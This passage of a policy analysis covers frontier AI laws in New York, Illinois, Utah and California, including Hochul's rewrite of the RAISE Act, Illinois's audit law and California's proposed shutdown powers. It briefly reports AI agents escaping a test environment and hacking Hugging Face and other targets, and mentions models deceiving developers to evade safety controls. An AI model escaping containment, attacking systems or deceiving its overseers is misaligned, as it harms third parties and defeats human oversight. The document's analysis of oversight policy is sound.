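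### How a governor rewrites a bill that has passed

In New York, the governor often negotiates changes to a bill after both houses have passed it. By a long-standing arrangement, the legislature holds the bill until the governor asks for it, which can take until the end of the year. Once it arrives, the governor normally has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. She can also propose chapter amendments, which are changes the legislature agrees to make later in return for her signature.

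Under this process, as MultiState describes it, the governor negotiates changes with the bill's sponsors and the legislative leaders. If they agree, she signs the bill as passed, and the leaders introduce a second bill containing the changes. Both houses pass that bill in the new session, and the governor signs it too. No law obliges the legislature to pass the second bill, but according to MultiState no legislature has dared to break such an agreement. As of June 2025, Hochul had made changes to about one in seven of the bills sent to her and had used this process more than any of her predecessors.

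The practice gives a governor a great deal of power over a strong bill. She can take credit for signing it while removing what she dislikes, and avoid the criticism that follows a veto. The sponsors have to weigh her offer against having no law. They know she might veto the bill, because Hochul vetoed a ban on non-compete agreements in December 2023, six months after it passed the legislature. Two thirds of each house could override a veto, as in California, but by December the session's regular business is long over.

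### The negotiation of December 2025

The RAISE Act reached Hochul on December 9, 2025, and she had until December 20 to decide. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, she returned it the same day with the whole text crossed out and proposed California's SB 53, almost word for word, in its place. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky quoted a person who had seen the changes and understood her message as "Take it or leave it."

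The sponsors won some concessions from Hochul. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the two sides first reached a stalemate, with Hochul treating her proposal as a best offer. The legislators then restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and won a new state office with wider powers than California's agency has. They also changed the wording on safety frameworks so that a company must describe "in detail" how it *handles* risks, instead of how it *approaches* them, as Hochul had proposed. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions reports that she had wanted a flat $1 million penalty. The agreed limit was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The sponsors failed to save the release ban and the scope based on spending.

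Hochul signed the original bill on December 19. According to New York State Assembly records, the bill containing the agreed revision repeals the whole article that the original created and replaces it with a new one.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final law, signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
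| Special rule for distilled models | Yes, if their compute cost over $5 million | No | No |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it (levels 1 and 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more detail |
| Outside audit (level 3) | No | No | No |
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk (level 4) | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Regulator | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | No new office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
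| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The original Act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. On March 27, she signed the amending law, which moved the start date to January 1, 2027. On a literal reading of those dates, New York had a level 4 rule in force for eight days, but this had little practical importance because everyone involved knew the rule was about to disappear.

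In a memo accompanying her December signature, Hochul objected mainly that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", a passage quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The complaint has some merit, because the RAISE Act, unlike SB 1047, did not list what judges should consider when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. But if Hochul had only wanted more specificity, she could have asked for such a list, or for an agency to write detailed rules. Her proposal instead deleted the unreasonable-risk standard, which suggests that she objected to more than its wording.

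### What the lobbying record shows

Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York. In the week of Hochul's proposal, a political committee with money from the same firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running advertisements attacking the Act and Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the committee had "scared" the governor.

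That is a guess by someone who disliked the outcome, and money came from both sides. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said donations had no effect on the governor's decisions. The advertisements appeared in the same week as the proposal, which must have taken some time to prepare, so they may have influenced the later bargaining more than the opening offer.

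Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's changes went further than Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had sought, and that the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. Tech:NYC declined to comment, so these claims rest on anonymous people who had read the proposal. If they are right, Hochul was not simply passing on the local industry's demands.

Hochul may still have given other companies what they wanted. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had been urging major changes and suggesting that New York follow California's SB 53 more closely. A national developer that already has to comply with SB 53 saves money if New York copies it, even if a local trade group dislikes particular clauses. Hochul could also have been cautious and preferred a text that another Democratic governor had signed without much damage to himself, and the record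 is consistent with either explanation or both.

### Was signing different from a veto?

Another of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". The remark referred to Hochul's proposal, before the sponsors had won anything back. The comparison was reasonable because SB 53 already required the same companies to publish and follow safety frameworks. Repeating those requirements in New York law would have given New Yorkers hardly any new information, though it would have let their attorney general punish violations.

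The final law adds more than that, starting with the 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. A company must report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it is not certain. Any company subject to both New York's and California's laws will have to meet New York's deadline first, and the New York office may pass the reports it receives to other governments. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, as in California.

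But the faster deadline applies to a narrower set of events than the sponsors wanted. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a dangerous model from Northlight, the invented developer. Under the June bill, Northlight would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's definition, so Northlight would have to report the theft only after it had led to death or bodily injury. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Northlight must report such deception if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

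The new office in the Department of Financial Services may be more valuable than the deadline. The department already regulates banks' cybersecurity, and Davis Wright Tremaine says it has been at the forefront of that field for almost a decade. Large frontier developers will pay for the office in proportion to their size or on another basis the department sets. The office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report from 2028, including any changes to the law it recommends. It can also write regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements, which California's agency has no general power to do.

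This might help with the kind of barebones framework that Bullock attributes to xAI. The office could perhaps require Northlight to publish the test score at which it would withhold a model. The Act does not let the office choose that score, so the office can make levels 1 and 2 more demanding but cannot create a level 4 standard.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and paying its share of the office's costs. The Act gives the office no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is weaker than the licence it resembles. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid fees. A full year of fines comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million.

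The second enforcer matters if California's attorney general is slow, busy or unwilling. As an invented example, if each state had a 30 percent chance of pursuing a given violation and decided independently, the chance that at least one would act would be 51 percent. The two offices would probably look at the same evidence and influence each other, so the real gain would be smaller. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protections. The New York attorney general's penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under it.

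Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country", which was a reasonable claim at the time on reporting speed, repeat penalties and the regulator's powers. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* justified the Act by citing warnings about biological attacks and loss of control over AI, but the duties it described were to write, publish and follow plans. The final law is clearly better than a veto for someone who mainly wants faster and fuller disclosure, but no better or worse for someone who wants a state to forbid unreasonably dangerous deployments.

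### Governors as the weak point

The chance that a state enacts a rule, p, is the chance that its legislature passes the rule multiplied by the chance that the governor then accepts it. The legislatures of California and New York both passed level 4 rules, but neither governor accepted one. Governors therefore seem to be the main obstacle, at least in states where the legislature passes such a bill.

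New York has 213 legislators, but companies that want to stop a bill there need to persuade only the governor. A governor also answers for the whole state's economy and gets the blame if a prominent company leaves. Legislators who expect the governor to stop a bill can vote for it at little political risk, as some may have done with California's SB 1047, and New York's members also know that Hochul often rewrites what they pass. A friendlier governor would raise p by less than one would expect from the votes, because some legislators would become more careful if they expected their text to become law unchanged.

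But two governors are a very small sample. If half of all governors would sign a level 4 bill, the first two to receive one would both refuse a quarter of the time. If 70 percent would sign, both would refuse 9 percent of the time. These figures assume independent decisions, but Hochul's was connected to Newsom's, because her proposal was the law he had signed two months earlier. The two refusals are therefore weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

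That connection could also help advocates. If California had enacted a release standard in 2025, Hochul would have had a stronger text to copy, and companies asking her to match California would have been asking for that standard. She made her decision under unusual federal pressure, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, although she had made her opening offer two days before the order. Both governors are Democrats from states with large technology industries, and both made these decisions before the AI incidents of 2026.

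## Illinois's audit law and the spread of similar bills

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law requires the largest developers to undergo outside audits, which California and New York had dropped from their bills. Two technology trade associations, NetChoice (2026) and CCIA (2026), had asked Pritzker to veto the bill because of the audits, but he signed it and, unlike Hochul, did not demand a rewrite.

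### What the law requires

Most of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows the earlier laws. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. From January 1, 2027, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a large frontier developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers have 72 hours, as in New York, to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement, pay a share of the agency's costs, and let safety staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

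The duties to publish and follow a safety framework start a year later, on January 1, 2028. The framework clause is weaker than New York's in one respect. It requires a company to describe how it "approaches" its risks, wording that New York's sponsors persuaded Hochul to replace.

The audits also start in 2028. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements about risk. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance.

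If Northlight, the invented developer, promised to test a model for two weeks but tested it for only three days, the auditor would have to report the breach and the attorney general could sue. If it had promised only three days, the auditor would report that it had complied, even if the auditor thought three days was reckless. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the same point about the law's limits and adds that several developers' frameworks are too vague to audit. For example, a company could do nothing and still keep one framework's promise that "we may also solicit external expert input".

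The independence rules bar the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but the state does not license auditors. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient.

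Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, though the company may require them to work on its premises and may restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The attorney general can ask for access, but the company may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. State officials could therefore miss the most important passages unless they open an investigation.

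Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit is a violation, but a bad result alone is not. Even a $3 million fine is less than 0.6 percent of the yearly revenue of any company the audit rule covers, so companies may care more about the embarrassment of a published report than about the fine.

### Who opposed the audits, and why two developers did not

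The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). All five senators who voted against it were Republicans, the Daily Herald reported, but several other Republicans sponsored it, including John Curran, the party's Senate leader. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Curran complained in committee that the draft would have let his next-door neighbour serve as an auditor. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, then added rules on who could conduct audits, and Curran became a chief co-sponsor on the day of the House vote.

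The organised opposition came from technology trade associations. NetChoice told legislators that no company could realistically meet the audit requirement, because the auditing profession lacked the infrastructure and the bill left the duties undefined. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wanted Illinois to wait until California and New York had results to evaluate. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

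The shortage of auditors is a problem. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to combine auditing experience, AI expertise and financial independence from the developers (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). But the first audits come almost eighteen months after the law's signing, and requiring developers to buy audits gives other firms a reason to learn how to do them. TechNet's objection would be stronger if the Illinois law required auditors to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, which it does not.

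The American Innovators Network, which had lobbied against New York's bill, warned that startups with few or no lawyers would have to pay for audits. The audit rule exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, which includes nearly all startups. The group's director, Jeremy Kudon, replied that $500 million would soon be an ordinary sum for an AI company and that firms adapting other people's open models might count as frontier developers. His second worry has some support in the law, which counts the computing power used to train the original model as well as any later training. But a small firm that qualified this way would only have to report on new models and incidents, and would not need an audit.

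OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. This surprised Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had fought OpenAI over California's law. He told Politico he had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the California and New York laws without audits.

OpenAI's stated reason was that matching laws in several large states would give it one set of rules while Congress was deadlocked. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, also said that government oversight gives the public confidence in AI. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, he said he had expected states like California to regulate whatever the industry did, and that the remaining question was what kind of regulation they would choose. Anthropic had already supported SB 53. Its requests helped shape the Illinois amendments, as did those of the state's emergency management agency,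 the advocacy group Secure AI and Senate Republicans. Among other changes, the amendments moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028.

The low cost of complying probably made the law easier to support. Both companies already have to publish and follow a framework in California, and Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois law to add no significant expense for more than a year. An audit also costs little compared with liability for a disaster. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI had earlier supported another Illinois bill that would have let AI developers escape liability for catastrophic harm. Lehane later called that support an oversight and said the company had never favoured the liability shield. SB 315 does not give injured people a right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws unchanged.

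### Whether state laws only get weaker

SB 315 shows that a frontier safety bill can gain requirements as it moves through a legislature, even though California's bill was vetoed and New York's was weakened in a rewrite. The Illinois sponsor started from two disclosure laws, added an audit, and then made the audit clause more demanding in committee, although the amendments also delayed it. The law firm Cooley (2026) reads the Act as a sign that regulation is moving from requiring documents to requiring proof that companies do what those documents say they will.

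But Illinois only moved from level 2 to level 3, which requires audits. Level 4, a release standard, would let the state forbid something a company has never promised to avoid, so support for audits does not imply support for a release standard.

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0, with support from safety advocates and two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The result shows that the audit had become politically safe, but not how many members would have voted for a bill that the two companies opposed.

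The Illinois result fits the theory that the leading developers decide how strict a state law can be. California and New York removed audits while companies were fighting their bills, and Illinois kept them when two large developers were in favour. But NetChoice, CCIA, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress all opposed the audit rule, so opposition from the wider technology industry was not enough to block it. The outcome may depend mainly on whether the few companies that the law would bind are united against it.

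Lehane's account also supports the earlier finding that governors are the main obstacle. He told Politico that OpenAI had particular success shaping the California and New York laws through the governors' offices, because Newsom and Hochul worried that an overly strict law would cost their states part of the AI economy. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions, and lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence. Pritzker's signature is only modest evidence that a governor would resist such pressure, because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted him to sign this bill.

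### Utah's bill and the White House

Republican legislators have also tried to copy California's law. Doug Fiefia, a member of Utah's House and a former Google sales manager, sponsored HB 286 in January 2026. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required developers to create, implement and publish a public safety plan, a level 2 duty. Fiefia paired this with a child protection plan for chatbots, and in the floor debate he spoke about a teenager who had died after using a chatbot.

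Leicht predicted that concern for children would do nothing for rules on catastrophic risk, but Utah's bill combined the two. Its child protection plan may have persuaded committee members who would not have supported a bill about biological weapons and runaway models alone, although their unanimous vote doesn't show their reasons.

White House officials then spoke to Fiefia several times over about two weeks and urged him not to go on with the bill, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. On February 12, the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which gives no legal argument. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told KUER (2026), a Salt Lake City radio station, that the White House had national security concerns, but did not explain them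 when asked.

Fiefia does not appear to have withdrawn his bill. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that, a few days after the memo, House majority leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside on the calendar without a vote. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on March 3, three days before the session ended. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill died in the Senate, but the action history kept by the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, shows no Senate action.

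The memo very probably killed the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz responded to it by saying that he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the proposal. Melissa McKay, who campaigned for the bill, directly blamed the memo in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). She is not neutral, and House leaders may have had their own doubts, but no other event explains why a bill with unanimous committee support stopped so suddenly.

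For the baseline, then, federal pressure made Utah do less than it probably would have done alone. The rule it lost was at level 2, so the case offers little evidence about standards set by a state.

The intervention annoyed other Republicans. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, as Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports. In September, Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, called for Congress to require whistleblower protection and safety reports, both central to HB 286, according to Gehrke's *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (2026). A Republican politician can therefore want the duties in the California law and still prefer that states not impose them.

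Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, also said he would rather let federal regulators lead, and he declined to advance AI bills backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*. Those bills dealt with matters such as the use of people's names and likenesses, not frontier safety. Still, his refusal suggests that Republican legislatures would pass fewer AI laws than their members propose even if the White House stopped writing to them.

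### A small share of state AI bills

Most state AI legislation does not address catastrophic risk. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that state AI bills rose from under 200 in 2023 to more than 1,200 in 2025, of which 145 became law. Governors signed two frontier safety laws in 2025, SB 53 and the first version of the RAISE Act, equal to about 1.4 percent of the 145. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts frontier safety at "only a handful of bills each session".

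The other bills cover subjects such as chatbots used by children and software used by employers. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that after governors blocked broad bills, legislators returned with more targeted ones. The large total is good evidence that states want to regulate AI products, but poor evidence for the value of p for a frontier safety rule, because only a few legislators have proposed one.

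| State and bill | Strongest obligation | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm (level 4) | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Follow a published safety framework (level 2) | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | No deployment at unreasonable risk of critical harm (level 4) | Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature replace it |
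| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Follow a published safety framework (level 2) | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Yearly outside audit (level 3) | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Utah, HB 286 (2026) | Implement a published safety plan (level 2) | House leaders set it aside without a final vote |
| Michigan, HB 4668 | Similar to SB 53, according to The New Republic | Not enacted |
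| Massachusetts, frontier safety bill | Similar to SB 53, according to The New Republic | Not enacted |

The New Republic described the Michigan and Massachusetts bills as moving through their statehouses at the same time as Illinois's. By early December 2026, none of Michigan, Massachusetts, or Connecticut had become the fourth state with a comprehensive frontier AI law.

Both level 4 bills in the table predate the summer of 2025. Lehane called all three states that have enacted laws "deep blue". Illinois shows that Republicans in such a state will vote for an audit requirement, but no Republican-controlled state has yet enacted even a disclosure law for frontier models.

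### How the states coordinate

States have kept their frontier laws similar partly by copying definitions. Latham & Watkins describes the thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws as materially identical, so a company has to work out only once whether it is a large frontier developer. Copying also saves a legislature months of drafting. Edly-Allen filed the first of her four AI amendments to SB 315 on May 11, and both houses had passed the bill 16 days later.

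A state law can also avoid duplication by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least as strict on incident reporting and audits and that address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal rule instead of the corresponding state duties. If it then breaks the federal rule, it also violates the Illinois Act, and the state attorney general can enforce the federal rule against it.

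Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the equivalent clauses in California and New York do not require the federal rule to include audits. If Congress passed a disclosure law without audits and left state law in place, developers might be able to satisfy California and New York by following the federal law, but they would still need an auditor for Illinois. The Illinois clause does not protect against preemption. Unless Representative Trahan's floor replaces it, Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar state audit requirements outright, possibly before any company had completed an Illinois audit.

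The Illinois clause covers only federal rules, so a company that has met California's requirements still has to report and file separately in Illinois, even where the duties are the same.

Legislators also coordinate in person. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a national task force on state AI policy at Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers. Fiefia has argued that such cooperation answers complaints about a patchwork of state laws. In June 2026, he was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter opposing the House proposal for a three-year freeze. Lawmakers can agree much more easily that states should keep their authority than on how to use it, and signing the letter did not commit any of them to a frontier safety bill.

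OpenAI calls coordination among states "reverse federalism". Lehane uses the term for a strategy in which several large states pass matching laws, creating a national standard that Congress could later adopt. He told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's success in getting states to pass nearly identical privacy laws. Many privacy advocates regard those laws as gifts to the industry, but Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time.

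In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a state law should contain a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. These requirements go no higher than level 3. He warned states against "policy creep" and argued that they should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which he would leave to federal experts. A state that set its own limit on what a model may do would probably have to do both. OpenAI's strategy therefore supports state laws up to the level Illinois has reached and gives companies an argument against going higher.

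### What copying speeds up and what it may fix in place

Within ten months of Newsom signing SB 53, two more states adopted its main terms. The three states hold a large part of the country's population and economy, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". A legislator in a fourth state can propose terms that three governors have signed into law and that companies already know how to follow. Shared definitions would also make a stricter rule easier to copy. If California enacted a release standard for large frontier developers, New York and Illinois could add the same clause without first debating which companies it should cover.

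The danger is that every state copies a modest rule and treats it as the proper limit. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that the duties in SB 315 were small relative to the technology and might "get locked in as the long-term norm". There is already some sign of this. Kudon attacked the Illinois audits for breaking what he called an agreed principle that three states would follow one framework. NetChoice told Pritzker that supporters misled people by describing the bill as aligned with the other two laws. Once states share a text, opponents can object to any addition because it is different, without showing that it is a bad idea.

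Illinois added the audits despite that argument, so states can go beyond the text their laws share. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as one regulatory template to which Illinois added features. Developers have also changed their position. OpenAI put audits on its list of essential elements after Illinois had passed its audit requirement, and in September 2026 it endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors, according to Forkast (2026). The largest companies decide what to accept partly based on what they expect legislatures to pass without their support.

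Copying seems to make levels 1 to 3 much more likely in a new state, but to do little for level 4 until one state has enacted it. Whether the template comes to include a standard set by a state depends mainly on whether any state will enact one first. NYU Stern's centre has urged other states to set one by defining what counts as an adequate safety framework.

### Why one large state may be enough

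People who want stronger rules may not need many states to pass them. A company normally sells the same frontier model across the country, and training is too expensive for it to easily make a separate one for each state. If California required developers to keep a dangerous ability out of a model before release, the cheapest way to comply would often be to sell the safer model everywhere. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* similarly warns that California could in effect dictate AI policy to the rest of the country.

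Disclosure crosses state lines even more easily, since anyone in Utah can read a framework that a company publishes for California. The Illinois audits will probably be useful outside the state too. They cover how a company follows its framework for all its frontier models, wherever its customers live, and the company must post the redacted report on its website. If the report describes a failure to follow the framework, the attorneys general of California and New York could use it as a lead, because their states' laws also require companies to follow their frameworks.

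The argument is weaker for rules that a company can follow in one state alone. A developer may be able to block certain requests only for users in that state, which is much cheaper than retraining the model. It could also refuse to offer a model there. A threat to do so would be more believable against a small state than against California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based and where a law can cover the development of a model as well as its sale.

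If one large state is enough, p is the chance that at least one such state acts, which is higher than the chance for any particular state. Suppose three large states each had a 20 percent chance of enacting a release standard over some period. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Their decisions wouldn't be independent, because governors and legislators watch one another and the same companies lobby all of them, so the true figure would be lower. A national effect that depends on one state is fragile, since a single governor, court ruling or act of Congress could end it.

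## California's proposals after the AI incidents of 2026

In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let California's attorney general ask a judge to halt a dangerous AI model. In November 2026, he asked for a law letting state officials order the shutdown themselves, leaving the company to go to court afterwards. Because the same governor took both positions, this is the closest available before-and-after test of whether alarming events push a state towards levels 4 and 5. The test is flawed because Newsom's own situation had also changed. By late 2026, he had only weeks left in office and was widely expected to run for president.

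### The incidents and the September order

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California's lawsuit over the attack involves hundreds of agents, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*. CalMatters, a California news organisation, reports that AI agents also attacked governments, banks and other private companies. The state reported "dozens" of recent escapes in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents leading developers had disclosed by early November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion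 in damage. Leicht had doubted that warning shots of this kind would produce rules on catastrophic risk.

Newsom connected his plans to the July attack. "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this," he told Politico in mid-September, in an interview reprinted in California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026). He also blamed the Trump administration for doing nothing. But he announced the plans about two months after the attack and a week after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit with a warning about losing control of AI. Coxon's warning drew in members of Congress who rarely comment on AI, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The incidents may have persuaded Newsom to act, but he may have spoken when he did because of the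 public alarm.

By then he had signed two bills on AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that will hold a state credential to assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In Illinois, by contrast, developers must buy audits, but the state does not license the auditors.

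The two laws are weak evidence of the incidents' effect, because both bills were already in the legislature when the attack happened. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write safety standards, according to EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. Those standards would have been voluntary, modeled on the LEED ratings for green buildings, so even that version would not have reached level 4.

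On September 18 Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which sped up the implementation of both laws. The Government Operations Agency must now publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Newsom also told the agency and the Office of Emergency Services to advise, by November 16, on three possible requirements for large frontier developers: on-site auditors, outside verification of their safety filings, and an independently tested "kill switch". They were also to consider whether companies should have to report more kinds of loss of control over a model.

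Newsom's order put no new duty on any developer. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) contrasted it with SB 1047, a tougher bill he had vetoed two years before. That bill would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down. The order asked experts to study these ideas.

### What the November report proposes

Newsom released the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on November 18. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, who both worked in the White House, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. The report covers only catastrophic risk, leaving out job losses, discrimination and harm to children. It proposes rules at levels 4 and 5, whereas Newsom's previous expert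 group proposed nothing at either level in 2025.

Its central recommendation, which is level 4, is that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international ones. Accounts differ on who would have to meet them. The governor's summary refers to all AI companies, whereas UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, refers to major developers of advanced models. The three existing state laws exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less from their main duties. Applying the new standards to every company would be a large expansion, and a sponsor who needed to compromise would probably concede that first.

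The wording of such a standard would determine how tightly it binds a company. If the state required Northlight, the invented developer, to "test adequately for biological risk", the company would have almost as much freedom as under its own framework. A maximum permitted score on a laboratory-planning test would leave it much less.

The report also proposes compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Licensed verification organizations would write test procedures based on the state's standards, examine the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, whereas Illinois officials will normally receive a redacted report. Testing against a state standard would be the main way to enforce level 4, while a level 3 audit checks whether a company has kept its own promises.

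The division of labour could weaken the rule, though. If the state writes a general standard and the auditor works out what it means in practice, the auditor decides much of what counts as safe enough. A company that chooses and pays its auditor then regains some influence over the rule, which moves it back towards level 3. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Under the report's plan, the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself. That would protect independence more than the threat of revocation, but it is one of the report's more tentative recommendations.

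Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Reporting is a form of disclosure, so this proposal belongs with level 1. The report also proposes widening the set of incidents that companies must report, which may matter more than the deadline. California's current definition doesn't cover a stolen model until somebody has been hurt, so a shorter deadline alone would not require companies to report the theft before then.

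The proposed shutdown power is at level 5. State officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. CalMatters describes the power as a response to companies that refuse to contain a system themselves. The order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it, but the model would stay off in the meantime unless a judge suspended the order. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate each case afterwards. Large developers would also have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down.

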